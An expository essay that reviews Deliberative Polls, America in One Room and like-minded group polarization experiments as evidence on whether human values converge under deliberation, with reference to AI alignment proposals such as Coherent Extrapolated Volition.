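# Deliberative polls and group deliberation experiments as evidence on whether human values converge

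## What deliberation experiments do and how they bear on shared values

Since the 1990s, political scientists have gathered groups of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, to discuss contested public questions, and have surveyed their opinions before and after. They wanted to know what the public would think about issues such as crime or immigration if it gave them serious attention. Their results also bear on whether people with opposed values would come to agree if they reasoned together under good conditions, and on what they would agree about. Philosophers have mostly pursued this question by thought experiment. People might come to share values, or they might keep their own values and agree only about the facts, which policy to adopt, or what the choice involves.

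The question matters for proposals that artificial intelligence should serve what people would want on reflection, which may differ from what they ask for today. In the best known of these, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should model human minds and work out what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think more quickly, were more like the people they hope to be, and had matured further in one another's company. This is a version of idealized reflection, a hypothetical process in which people reconsider their values with full information, ample time and sound reasoning.

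Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B, so a helper who knows this and hands him box A has not helped him. Learning where the diamond is would change Fred's request but not his wish. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so reflection removes the wish itself. Better information should resolve much human disagreement if most of it resembles the mistake about the boxes. It will resolve much less if people disagree because they care about different things, and agreement will then depend on whether reflection changes what they care about.

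Yudkowsky did not assume that reflection would bring everyone together. His AI acts only on goals for which people's extrapolated wishes "cohere", meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. He uses "converge" for a separate question, whether the future course of people's wishes is predictable at all. Where it is not, the AI should leave options open. A firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent, so coherence is not the same as majority support. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Later in the same paper he changed his mind and moved these rules from the starting design to a list of things humanity might choose for itself. On either version, the AI would have little basis for acting if reflection left people as far apart as before.

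Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) face the same difficulty in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They want powerful AI systems to follow the "will of humanity", which they define as every person's considered preferences over possible futures. They concede that reaching a single decision from these preferences requires a rule for combining them, but they take no firm position on which rule to use. The more people's considered preferences conflict, the more the decision depends on the rule.

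Deliberation experiments are of interest because they move real people a short way toward idealized reflection, which nobody can actually carry out. James Fishkin and Robert Luskin, the political scientists most closely associated with the method, describe their aim in terms close to Yudkowsky's. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005), they say they want to gauge what people would think "if they thought, knew, and talked more about the issues", and they present this as a replacement for the philosopher's thought experiment. Knowing more, thinking more and talking with others all have counterparts in Yudkowsky's list. His remaining condition, that people become more like the people they wish they were, has no counterpart in the experiments, because no one at a weekend event tries to improve the participants' characters.

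### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, researchers have since run more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The organisers begin with a random sample of the population concerned. They often stratify it by sampling separately within groups such as regions or age bands, so that each group appears in roughly its proper share. They interview the sample before inviting anyone to the event, so the first answers come from people who have had no reason to prepare, and the organisers can later compare those who accepted the invitation with those who declined.

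Those who accept receive a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board with differing views checks it for accuracy and balance. It contains both facts and debatable claims about what a policy would do. In the weeks before the event, participants start to follow the subject in the news and discuss it at home, mostly with people who already agree with them. The organisers of a Danish Deliberative Poll on whether to adopt the euro saw the effect of this in an extra survey on arrival. Fishkin and Luskin report that supporters of the euro had by then learned more of the facts that favoured a yes vote, and opponents more of those that favoured a no. During the weekend, each camp learned facts that it had so far avoided. This is only one poll, but it suggests why organisers take such care over balance.

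The event usually lasts a long weekend. The organisers randomly assign participants to small groups. In America in One Room, a 2019 national poll of American voters, these groups averaged about 13 people. Trained moderators encourage quiet members to speak, restrain talkative ones and make sure the group hears all the main arguments in the briefing document. They do not give their own views or call votes. Each group then agrees on questions to put to panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another, in sessions that everyone attends. The group does not have to agree on anything else, and Fishkin and Luskin remark that groups tend to pick questions because their members differ over the answer.

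At the end, every participant confidentially answers the original questionnaire again. If funding allows, a control group drawn from the same population answers the same questions without receiving the materials or attending the event, so researchers can separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of news events during the same period.

Deliberative Polls bring participants together for a weekend of discussion instead of just sending them the briefing document. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies in which information alone produced little or no change of opinion. Discussion is also part of what Fishkin and Luskin mean by deliberation, which is weighing arguments in a discussion that is informed, balanced, conscientious (people listen as well as talk, and stay civil), substantive (they judge arguments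 on their merits, not by who makes them) and comprehensive (every view with a sizeable following gets a hearing). These are all rules of procedure. Some philosophers also require participants to argue only from principles that everyone could be expected to accept. Deliberative Polls don't require this, which makes them useful for studying whether values converge, because an experiment that required shared premises would build in part of the agreement it was meant to test for.

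The Deliberative Poll is one kind of mini-public, in which citizens chosen largely by lot deliberate on a public question. Most other kinds seek a joint result. Fishkin and colleagues describe citizens' juries, in which up to about two dozen people try to agree on recommendations, and consensus conferences, for which organisers pick about 14 people from a larger pool of volunteers. Citizens' assemblies are larger, meet over several weekends and vote on what to recommend. The one that considered electoral reform in British Columbia had about 160 members.

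A recommendation can be a better guide for a government than questionnaire results, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about values. Members may vote for a text because they have come to believe in it, because it is the best compromise available, or because it is unpleasant to hold out against a friendly majority on the last day. The confidential questionnaire used in a Deliberative Poll removes much of the pressure to go along with the majority. But because participants don't have to settle on anything, they have no reason to look for terms that others can accept, so the method may miss agreement they could have reached if asked.

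### What people can agree about

Suppose a town is considering whether to close its main street to cars. One resident thinks it very important that children can walk about safely. This is a value, meaning something she holds to be important in itself or as an ultimate standard. She also thinks the closure would not harm the shops, which is a factual belief that a year's takings could prove wrong. Her support for the closure is a policy opinion that depends on both. Her neighbour cares most about the shopkeepers' livelihoods and opposes the plan. Then he reads that trade rose in towns that tried something similar, and he changes his mind. The two now hold the same policy opinion and their factual beliefs are closer, but their values have not changed. If the takings later fall, they will probably disagree about the closure again.

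Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, make a similar distinction between values and preferences. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. They want AI systems to follow values rather than preferences because preferences, like the neighbour's first opinion of the street plan, depend on what a person currently understands about the options.

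Fishkin and Luskin report a finding from several Deliberative Polls that shows why the distinction matters. They used statistical models to predict participants' policy opinions from their values and their beliefs about the facts, and the models tended to account for more of the variation in opinion after deliberation than before. Participants seem to have become better at connecting what they support with what they care about. This makes each person's views more coherent, but it need not bring different people closer together. If two residents with opposed values had both been answering more or less at random, a weekend of careful thought might leave them further apart on the street plan.

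Agreement can also be of two kinds. Substantive agreement is agreement on which option is best, as when the whole town wants the street closed. Meta-agreement is agreement on the dimension along which the options differ, without agreement on which is best, as when residents all see a scale from open traffic through weekend closure to a permanent ban but disagree about which point on it is best. Fishkin and Luskin found signs of meta-agreement in their data. Single-peakedness (roughly, the degree to which people's rankings fit one such scale) rose, at least on issues that were not already prominent. They cautioned that participants may not agree more about the answer.

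### Four tests for any study

How much we can learn about shared values from an experiment depends on what the researchers measured, what they compared it with, whom they studied, and how long any change lasted.

Studies of deliberation often ask about policy rather than values. In *Considered Opinions*, for instance, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) tracked changes in policy preferences at a British Deliberative Poll and asked how far learning explained them. Other questionnaires mix several kinds of item. At a 2007 poll in Sofia on the Roma minority, whose results Stanford University publishes, the share of participants who thought that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent, while the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease" rose from 60 to 69 per cent. A policy opinion became more favourable while a factual belief became harsher,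 and neither item asked participants what they held to be important. Some items come nearer to values. At a 2008 Hungarian poll on unemployment, agreement that finding a job is a person's own responsibility rose from 26 to 44 per cent, but even that could reflect a new belief about how many jobs there were.

Convergence is a fall in the distance between people's positions, and the average can shift without it. If every resident of the imaginary town moved two steps towards closing the street, they would be just as divided as before. Fishkin and Luskin found that the spread of opinion within the small groups sometimes shrank and sometimes grew.

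Without a control group, a before-and-after difference may partly reflect events outside the room. A control group that stays at home addresses this problem, but does not show which part of the weekend caused the change: the reading, the experts, the conversation with strangers, or the knowledge that television cameras were present. Fishkin and Luskin admitted in 2005 that they had only begun to find out. The cause matters for the question about values. If the briefing document accounts for most of the change, people probably corrected their factual beliefs, whereas if the conversation does, they may have changed what they care about, although they may also simply have wanted to get along.

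The sources disagree about how representative the participants are. Fishkin and Luskin call them highly representative, only slightly older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who stayed away. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood report data from 14 polls in which roughly three quarters of the people invited did not come. Attendance ranged from nearly 92 per cent at a local poll in China to about 4 per cent at one in Argentina, and those who came typically knew significantly more than those who did not. Both descriptions can be true, since a good average may hide some bad polls, so it seems wise to look up the attendance at each poll before trusting its result. People who attend may also have little chance to speak, or may not use it. O'Flynn and Sood say that a group of 20 with five hours for discussion has only ten minutes per person on average (simple division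 gives 15), and at two online polls many participants hardly spoke. Even a perfect sample of one country's voters would share a good deal of history and schooling, which limits what it can reveal about human values in general.

The standard design is weakest at testing whether changes of opinion last. Organisers usually give the second questionnaire just before people leave, when the arguments are fresh and participants are still enjoying each other's company. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, describes the participants in America in One Room as more moderate in the short run and invites students to discuss why they "ultimately went back to their old views". Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) returned to the same experiment in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* to see what remained. Yudkowsky had a much longer period in mind, and imagined giving someone new knowledge, having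 them sit and think for a year, and looking at their opinions after fifty years of growing up. An opinion that fades once people are back among their usual friends and news may have been a passing mood. It may equally have been their better judgement, weakened by the surroundings that had made them one-sided to begin with. A follow-up survey that records only their answers cannot settle which.

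## National Deliberative Polls and how long their effects last

Fishkin held his first Deliberative Poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). America in One Room, held in 2019, is more useful for judging how long the effects of deliberation last, because its organisers surveyed participants and a control group three more times over the following year or so.

NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from a national panel for a weekend at a Dallas hotel, from 19 to 22 September 2019. All but three finished. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. NORC also recruited a control group of 844 people from the same panel. Both groups rated 47 proposals before and after the weekend, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Politicians, including presidential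 candidates, were debating these proposals at the time, but the briefing document did not link any proposal to a candidate or party. The ratings record policy opinions, so they cannot show directly whether anyone's values changed.

### Which disagreements narrowed

In their 2021 article on the event, Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 proposals that they classify as extremely polarized by party. For a proposal to qualify, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had to start at one end of the 0-to-10 scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other. Most members of each party who took a position also had to be on the same side of the scale as their party's extreme group.

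Fishkin and colleagues recognise two forms of depolarization. It is one-sided if one party's average moves towards the midpoint of 5, or past it, while the other party's average makes no significant move towards the midpoint. It is two-sided if the two averages end up closer together, or if they end up on the same side of the midpoint. Both parties can therefore move in the same direction and still count as depolarized. Suppose Republicans go from 3 to 6 on some proposal while Democrats go from 6 to 9.5. This counts as depolarization because both parties are now in favour and disagree only about how strongly. It is not convergence, because the gap between them has grown from 3 points to 3.5.

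The table gives the average ratings for five of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues worked out the gaps from less rounded figures.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants must return home before applying to come back legally | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.9, 5.3 | 4.67, 2.88 |
| A government savings bond for every newborn child | 6.8, 3.5 | 2.7, 1.4 | 4.14, 2.16 |
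| A federal minimum wage of $15 an hour | 8.3, 6.3 | 3.3, 2.6 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2, 8.6 | 4.2, 6.2 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| A Green New Deal of public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 | 4.59, 4.98 |

On undocumented immigrants, Republicans moved 2.6 points towards the Democratic position, and their support for the proposal fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats moved 0.8 points in the same direction, so the gap still narrowed. Support for the savings bond fell in both parties, and among Democrats it dropped from 62 to 21 per cent. Republicans went from opposing the trade agreement to supporting it, but Democrats also became more supportive, so the gap shrank by an amount that could easily be due to chance. The gap on the Green New Deal did not shrink, because Republicans became slightly more opposed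 to it and Democrats hardly moved. The parties also ended up slightly further apart on expanding oil and gas production and on taxing capital gains like wages.

The parties rarely moved toward each other equally. Republicans accounted for most of the change on immigration, and Democrats for most of the change on the more expensive economic proposals. Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different conditions. These concerns are mostly about a policy's effects. The discussions of immigration were more personal, since many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

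Published counts of how many proposals depolarized range from 19 to 26 because they use different criteria:

- The count of 22 covers every proposal on which the party averages moved closer at all. The article's own item-by-item results show 23.
- The count of 19 covers proposals on which the gap fell by a statistically significant amount. It includes the trade agreement, which qualifies only because both parties ended up in favour.
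- The count of 20 covers proposals on which the parties moved significantly closer when compared with the control group. It too includes the trade agreement.
- The count of 26 applies only to participants who had begun at 0 or 10. The averages of these two extreme groups moved closer on every proposal.

The count of 26 is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who starts at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards. The control group gives a fairer test, since controls who started at 0 or 10 faced the same limit, and the participants still moved significantly more on all 26 proposals. The split between the two forms of depolarization is less reliable, because a summary table in the article lists only five two-sided cases, while the text describes eleven on the environment, the economy and health care alone. The size of the gap before and after deliberation is a safer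 guide than either label.

Fishkin and colleagues expected deliberation to narrow differences mainly where the parties started far apart. The results for the other 21 proposals support this, since the parties moved significantly closer on only five of them. The parties may have had less distance to close on these proposals, but the result also shows that a weekend of discussion does not bring people closer together on every issue.

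The participants also came to dislike the other party less. They rated each party on a "feeling thermometer", on which higher numbers mean warmer feelings. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed. Ratings tended to rise most among people who had given the most extreme answers on policy. Among the ten Republicans with the largest number of extreme answers, the rating rose from 5 to 29, although ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion. After these increases, members of both parties still rated the other party far lower than their own.

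### Why the parties moved closer

Earlier research gave reasons to expect the opposite. Partisans often argue against evidence they dislike and accept evidence that suits them, and groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. Fishkin and colleagues say some of their results surprised them.

Their explanation is partly that if partisans have mostly heard their own side's arguments, a fair hearing of the other side should move them towards it. They also draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people reason more accurately when they expect to have to justify their judgements or think those judgements will have consequences. Participants in a Deliberative Poll have to give reasons to a dozen strangers with different views and agree on questions for experts.

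The article explains the warmer feelings by the contact hypothesis, which holds that prejudice falls when members of two groups meet as equals and cooperate on a common task with institutional support. The small groups fit this description well. The two kinds of change may therefore have different causes. People may rate their opponents more kindly because they enjoyed their company, without accepting any of their arguments.

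### Ten months later

To see whether the effects lasted, Fishkin and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's ratings of the 26 polarized proposals into a single policy score. They reversed the scale where necessary so that 0 was the most liberal answer and 10 the most conservative. They then compared the scores from before the weekend, from its last day and from July 2020.

| Participants' average policy score | Before | Last day | July 2020 |
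|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change disappeared. Opinions on immigration had moved 1.17 points to the left over the weekend, but by July they were only about a third of a point to the left of where they started. The shift to the right on economic questions almost vanished. Nearly all of the small shift on health care remained. Across the 26 proposals, however, there was no lasting difference once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group.

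An average can shift without opinions converging, so the researchers also plotted each person's change against their starting score. During the weekend, people who began further right tended to move left, and people who began further left tended to move right, so opinions converged. By July both groups had moved a good part of the way back. The warmer feelings towards the other party faded similarly.

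Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not undermine a Deliberative Poll as a way of consulting the public. The poll is meant to show what people think when the arguments are fresh, and a government can act on the result even if participants later forget the arguments. They admit that this is still a problem for anyone who hopes to create a more deliberative society. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory, likewise concludes that three-day events may have limited benefits for society at large.

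The reversion matters more to the question of whether people converge. The participants' views moved closer under unusual conditions, then drifted apart after they went home to a bitter election campaign. We cannot tell whether longer or repeated deliberation would have kept their views closer.

### The puzzle of the votes

In October 2020, more than a year after the weekend, the researchers asked both groups how they would vote in the presidential election. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points among the 710 controls who answered, which was close to the national result, and by 28.2 points among the 463 participants. This difference is odd because the participants' policy opinions had largely gone back to where they started.

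Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the weekend caused a "civic awakening". By July 2020 the participants were following the campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. This had not been a topic of the event, and their knowledge of it had not improved by the last day, so they seem to have learned this on their own afterwards. The differences were largest among people with policy scores between 3 and 5, who had been the least engaged at the start. The researchers argue that because this group leaned slightly left, people in it who began to take politics seriously were more likely to end up voting for Biden.

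They tested the idea with mediation analysis, which divides the effect of attending into parts. Suppose attending raises some intermediate factor, such as attention to the campaign, by *a*, and each unit of this factor changes the chance of voting a certain way by *b*. The effect through this factor is then *ab*. If attending has an effect *c′* by other routes, the total effect is *c = c′ + ab*. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both the factor and the vote. This is demanding because a growing interest in politics, for example, could lead someone both to follow the campaign and to vote, whether or not the weekend played any part.

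The results support only part of the explanation. Attention to the campaign, confidence in one's own opinions and political knowledge helped predict whether people intended to vote, but only movement to the left during the weekend helped predict whether they intended to vote for Biden. That movement raised the chance of a Biden vote by about 2 percentage points overall and about 6 points in the middle group. Biden's share was about 15 points higher among participants than among controls, so the movement accounts for only a small part of the difference. When the researchers asked again after the election how people had voted, attention to the campaign did help predict a Biden vote, while confidence in one's own opinions no longer predicted anything.

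Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Controls were 11 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school and about 5 points more likely to be Republicans. Their policy scores were also 0.33 points more conservative, which is more than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved participants. Dropout does not seem to have added to these differences, since they stayed about the same from one survey to the next.

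Among the people who answered in October 2020, the participants included about 5 percentage points fewer Republicans and 3 points more Democrats than the controls. If every Republican and Democrat voted for their own party's candidate, this imbalance would add about 8 points to Biden's lead among participants. His lead was actually 24 points larger among participants than among controls, so party membership leaves most of the difference unexplained.

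Fishkin and colleagues made a more thorough adjustment. They built a statistical model that predicted the controls' votes from their 2019 answers, including their party, policy score and opinions of Trump and Biden, and then applied it to the participants. It predicted most participants' votes well, but those with policy scores between 3 and 5, especially those without a college degree, were more likely to support Biden than it predicted. This suggests that attending changed how this group voted, but gives less reason to think that it changed how participants voted in general.

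A model can adjust only for what the researchers measured. People willing to spend a weekend debating with strangers may differ from other voters in ways that no questionnaire captures, which could have affected how they responded to the campaign. The researchers did check one obvious possible difference. Before the event, participants and controls gave almost identical answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons for their views.

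Ms. Magazine's *A Year-Long Experiment Attempted to See if Americans Can Agree on Politics* (2020) reported that participants were more disappointed than controls with the government's response to the coronavirus. Fishkin and colleagues, who also considered the pandemic, report that this difference disappears when they compare people who began with similar policy opinions. The magazine also quotes Mike, a previously undecided voter who liked Biden's "rhetoric of bringing people together". One voter is weak evidence, but participants who had enjoyed a friendly weekend with their opponents may have preferred the candidate who promised to bring people together. The mediation analysis did not test this explanation.

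Fishkin and colleagues also found that policy scores predicted votes more strongly among participants than among controls, and most strongly when they used the scores from July 2020. This fits the idea that deliberation helps people connect their opinions. But as with the similar finding by Fishkin and Luskin, greater consistency need not bring people together. A conservative and a liberal who both start to vote according to their policy opinions will probably choose opposing candidates more reliably than before.

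### Later editions

Fishkin's laboratory and Helena, the organisation that funded the Dallas event, have continued the series with an online second edition on climate and energy. In their 2024 article, Fishkin and colleagues describe a platform with an automated moderator that has run Deliberative Polls with up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, a related paper by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, asks whether people who deliberate in this way become more thoughtful voters. If automated moderation works as well as trained human moderators, researchers could study discussions much longer than a weekend at a reasonable cost.

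The third edition, in 2023, covered American democracy, including voter access, the running of elections and reform of the Supreme Court. In Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, the organisers reported many significant changes towards agreement between the parties.

The fifth event brought 175 registered voters from Pennsylvania to Philadelphia to consider 65 proposals. Fishkin said afterwards that they had "consistently depolarized" on issues that cable news presents as hopeless partisan battles. Some of the figures in Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* show people moving towards the other party. Republican support for protecting immigrants who had arrived as children rose from 18 to 38 per cent, and Democratic support for requiring voters to show identification rose from 48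 to 57 per cent. But support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 41 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 9 to 30 per cent among Republicans, which widened the gap between the parties from 32 percentage points to 39.

The Pennsylvania participants also became less dissatisfied with American democracy, and the share who said they respected opposing political viewpoints rose from 72 to 91 per cent. The announcement gives no figures for a control group, so it is hard to say how much of the change the weekend caused. Only 175 people took part, so the results for each party are also less certain than those from Dallas.

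A Deliberative Poll in October 2025 did have control groups. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers. Polls on newer subjects like this could be useful to compare with Dallas, since voters may not yet have a party position to defend.

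### Volunteers, briefing materials and the wish to please

People invited to a Deliberative Poll can decline, and O'Flynn and Sood have shown that in some polls most do. Fishkin's answer is to draw the original sample at random and compare those who attend with those who do not. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes how NORC drew the sample for the democratic reform edition, using postal records to choose census tracts at random, then blocks within them, then individual addresses. This prevents the organisers from choosing people they expect to behave well, but reluctant people can still decline. The Dallas participants were better educated than the controls, and people who dread political arguments probably stayed at home. Their absence matters for a study of convergence because they may be the people least likely to change their minds in a group.

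The organisers also decide which proposals people discuss and which arguments they read. In Dallas, besides the usual checks on the briefing document, they had neutral fact-checkers answer questions during the weekend. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Fishkin and colleagues also point out that opinions moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. A document written to favour one party would probably not have moved opinions in both directions.

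The same defense works less well for the choice of topics. Since people moved in different directions on different subjects, an agenda with more economic proposals and fewer on immigration might have shifted the overall score to the right. For the democratic reform edition, a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the proposals, and Democracy Journal remarks that political scientists are not the final authority on how to save democracy. Even a politically balanced panel can leave out an option that many voters would have wanted to discuss.

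Finally, participants may give answers they think will please the organisers, who paid for the weekend, treated everyone kindly and will read the answers. Fishkin and colleagues rely on the confidential questionnaire, but confidentiality reduces pressure from the group more than the wish to please the organisers. The policy results offer some reassurance. People who wanted to seem reasonable would probably have moved towards the middle of the scale, but Democrats moved away from it on immigration, as did Republicans on the savings bond.

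The thermometer ratings are easier to doubt, because participants leaving an event meant to bring the parties together can guess which answer the organisers hope to see. The ratings later fell, but this does not show whether participants had answered sincerely, since real warmth might fade during an election campaign just as quickly as politeness.

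## Experiments with like-minded groups

Because the organisers in Dallas assigned people to small groups at random, Democrats and Republicans usually heard from each other. Experiments dating back to the 1960s show that people who talk only with their own side tend to agree more with one another afterwards, but on a more extreme version of what they already thought. Psychologists call this group polarization. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000) that the name is slightly misleading, because the group's members converge on a position more extreme than their original average instead of splitting into two poles.

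### The Colorado experiment

In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this on political questions with 63 citizens of two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in small groups with people from their own city to discuss an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. They gave their opinions privately on a numerical scale before and after trying to reach a group decision.

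The Boulder participants became more liberal on all three issues, and those from Colorado Springs became more conservative. Opinions within the groups became less diverse, while the gap between the two cities grew.

Opinions can converge within groups while the groups move further apart. Suppose a town is thinking of closing its main street. Three residents rate their support for the closure at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and three others rate theirs at 3, 4 and 5. Each group talks separately, and the supporters all end up at 8 and the opponents all at 3. The members of each group now agree completely, but the gap between the two averages has grown from 3 points to 5. A researcher who studied only one group would report convergence and miss the wider gap.

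The Colorado experiment was small and measured policy opinions rather than values. It also had no mixed groups for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of talking to like-minded people from the effect of talking at all.

### Earlier experiments

Researchers first found group polarization in studies of risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked male graduate students of industrial management how much risk they would accept in various situations. They answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups until each group agreed. Twelve of the 13 groups shifted towards greater risk, and so did the members' private opinions.

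Other researchers repeated the result and called it the "risky shift", but groups reliably became more cautious on some questions, such as whether to get married or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on which way the members already leaned. Stoner's groups moved furthest on questions where they started well towards the risky end, and hardly at all where they started near the middle.

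In France, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the research to political attitudes. According to Sunstein, French participants became more critical of the United States and its motives for giving economic aid after discussing the subject. He also describes an American experiment by David Myers and George Bishop, who grouped white participants by how prejudiced they were and asked them whether white racism was responsible for the conditions African Americans faced in American cities. After discussion, the more prejudiced participants rejected this more strongly than before, and the less prejudiced accepted it more strongly.

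Myers and Bishop asked partly about causes, so some of the change may have been in factual beliefs. In all these experiments, "extreme" means only closer to one end of the researchers' scale. Sunstein notes that it can matter a great deal whether researchers ask about "quotas" or about remedies for groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

A wish to conform cannot explain group polarization by itself, because people who only wanted to fit in would move to the group's average without changing it. Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for why the average moves.

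One explanation is that the group's pool of arguments is lopsided. If most members favour gun control, most of the arguments they can think of will favour it too. Each member already knows some of these arguments and hears the rest during the discussion, along with few objections. It is reasonable to become more confident after hearing several good new arguments, but the members have heard an unrepresentative sample of the arguments that exist.

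The other explanation is social comparison. People want to see themselves, and be seen by others, as holding the right sort of view to the right degree. Someone who thinks of himself as bold may find that the rest of the group is just as bold, and then has to take a riskier position to keep that image. Under this explanation, he can shift his position after learning where the others stand, even if he never hears their reasons.

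In 1967, Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt separated the effects of social comparison and arguments by letting people learn one another's positions without discussion. This produced a risky shift about half as large as discussion did, which suggests that social comparison accounts for part of the effect and arguments for much of the rest. But Sunstein adds that people may have shifted because they treated the others' positions as evidence about the right answer, rather than to protect their image. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui later tested whether people would give up money for fairness. Their results supported social comparison but not the argument pool explanation.

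Unlike like-minded groups, groups with equal numbers from two opposed extremes tend to move towards the middle, as one would expect if each half supplies arguments that the other lacks. Sunstein describes a study in which such groups converged most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies. They converged moderately on matters of taste, such as whether basketball is better than football, and least on public controversies such as capital punishment.

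This is one of the few results in the early research that compares different kinds of disagreement. The results for taste don't fit very well with the idea that discussion settles facts but not values. People moved further on whether basketball is better than football, a question no evidence can settle, than on capital punishment. Sunstein's explanation is that people have already heard most of the arguments about capital punishment, so another conversation adds little. An unfamiliar moral question would be a better test, because it would separate how much people's values are involved from how often they have had the argument before.

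Polarization is also stronger when members like one another or think they share an identity, and stronger still when a rival group is present. Some of what people say in such groups may be for show. In one set of experiments that Sunstein reports, people publicly agreed with obvious mistakes more often when they believed members of their own group had made them, but their private answers were about the same either way. Loyalty of that kind would have little effect on answers to a confidential questionnaire, but in the risk experiments and in Colorado, private opinions moved too.

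Neither explanation requires anyone to change their values. People might return to their earlier view after hearing the arguments their group left out, or after joining a different group whose good opinion they want. But if the same people meet for years, a position they first took for either reason may become part of their values, and experiments lasting an afternoon cannot rule this out.

### Small groups in 21 Deliberative Polls

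If discussion itself makes groups more extreme, the small groups in Deliberative Polls should show it. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues, including Fishkin, looked for this effect in 372 small groups from 21 polls, with 5,736 participants and 139 policy issues. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

They placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the neutral point, and calculated three measures for each combination:

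- Homogenization is *s₁ − s₂*, where *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations of opinion within the group before and after. A positive result means that members became more alike.
- Polarization is *(m₂ − m₁) × S*, where *m₁* and *m₂* are the group's average opinions before and after, and *S* is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A positive result means that the group moved further in the direction it already leaned.
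- Domination is *(m₂ − m₁) × R*, where *R* is 1 if the socially advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below. A positive result means that the group moved towards the view those members held at the start.

| Measure | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
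| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |

All of these averages are tiny, and they show that the groups became very slightly more moderate on average. For example, a group of 20 that started at 0.6 would have a polarization of −0.025 if five members each moved down by a tenth of the scale and nobody else moved. The averages were this small even though people did change their minds. The typical participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, and the typical group's average moved by about 0.09.

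These results count against the claim that discussion always makes groups more extreme, but they also weaken the case that it produces agreement. Group members changed their opinions a good deal but finished almost as far apart as they started. In America in One Room the parties did move closer, but mainly on proposals that had sharply divided them at the outset, whereas many of the 139 issues in this study were less partisan, such as how an American utility should meet future demand for electricity.

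Luskin and colleagues attribute the small averages to influences on people's opinions before they arrive. One-sided news and like-minded friends push opinions apart, so careful discussion should bring them back together. But ignorance and inattention keep opinions near the middle, so discussion should also spread them out. If the two influences are about equally strong, these changes will cancel out on average. The researchers therefore treat results near zero as a sign that participants were weighing the arguments, since social pressure would have produced clearly positive ones.

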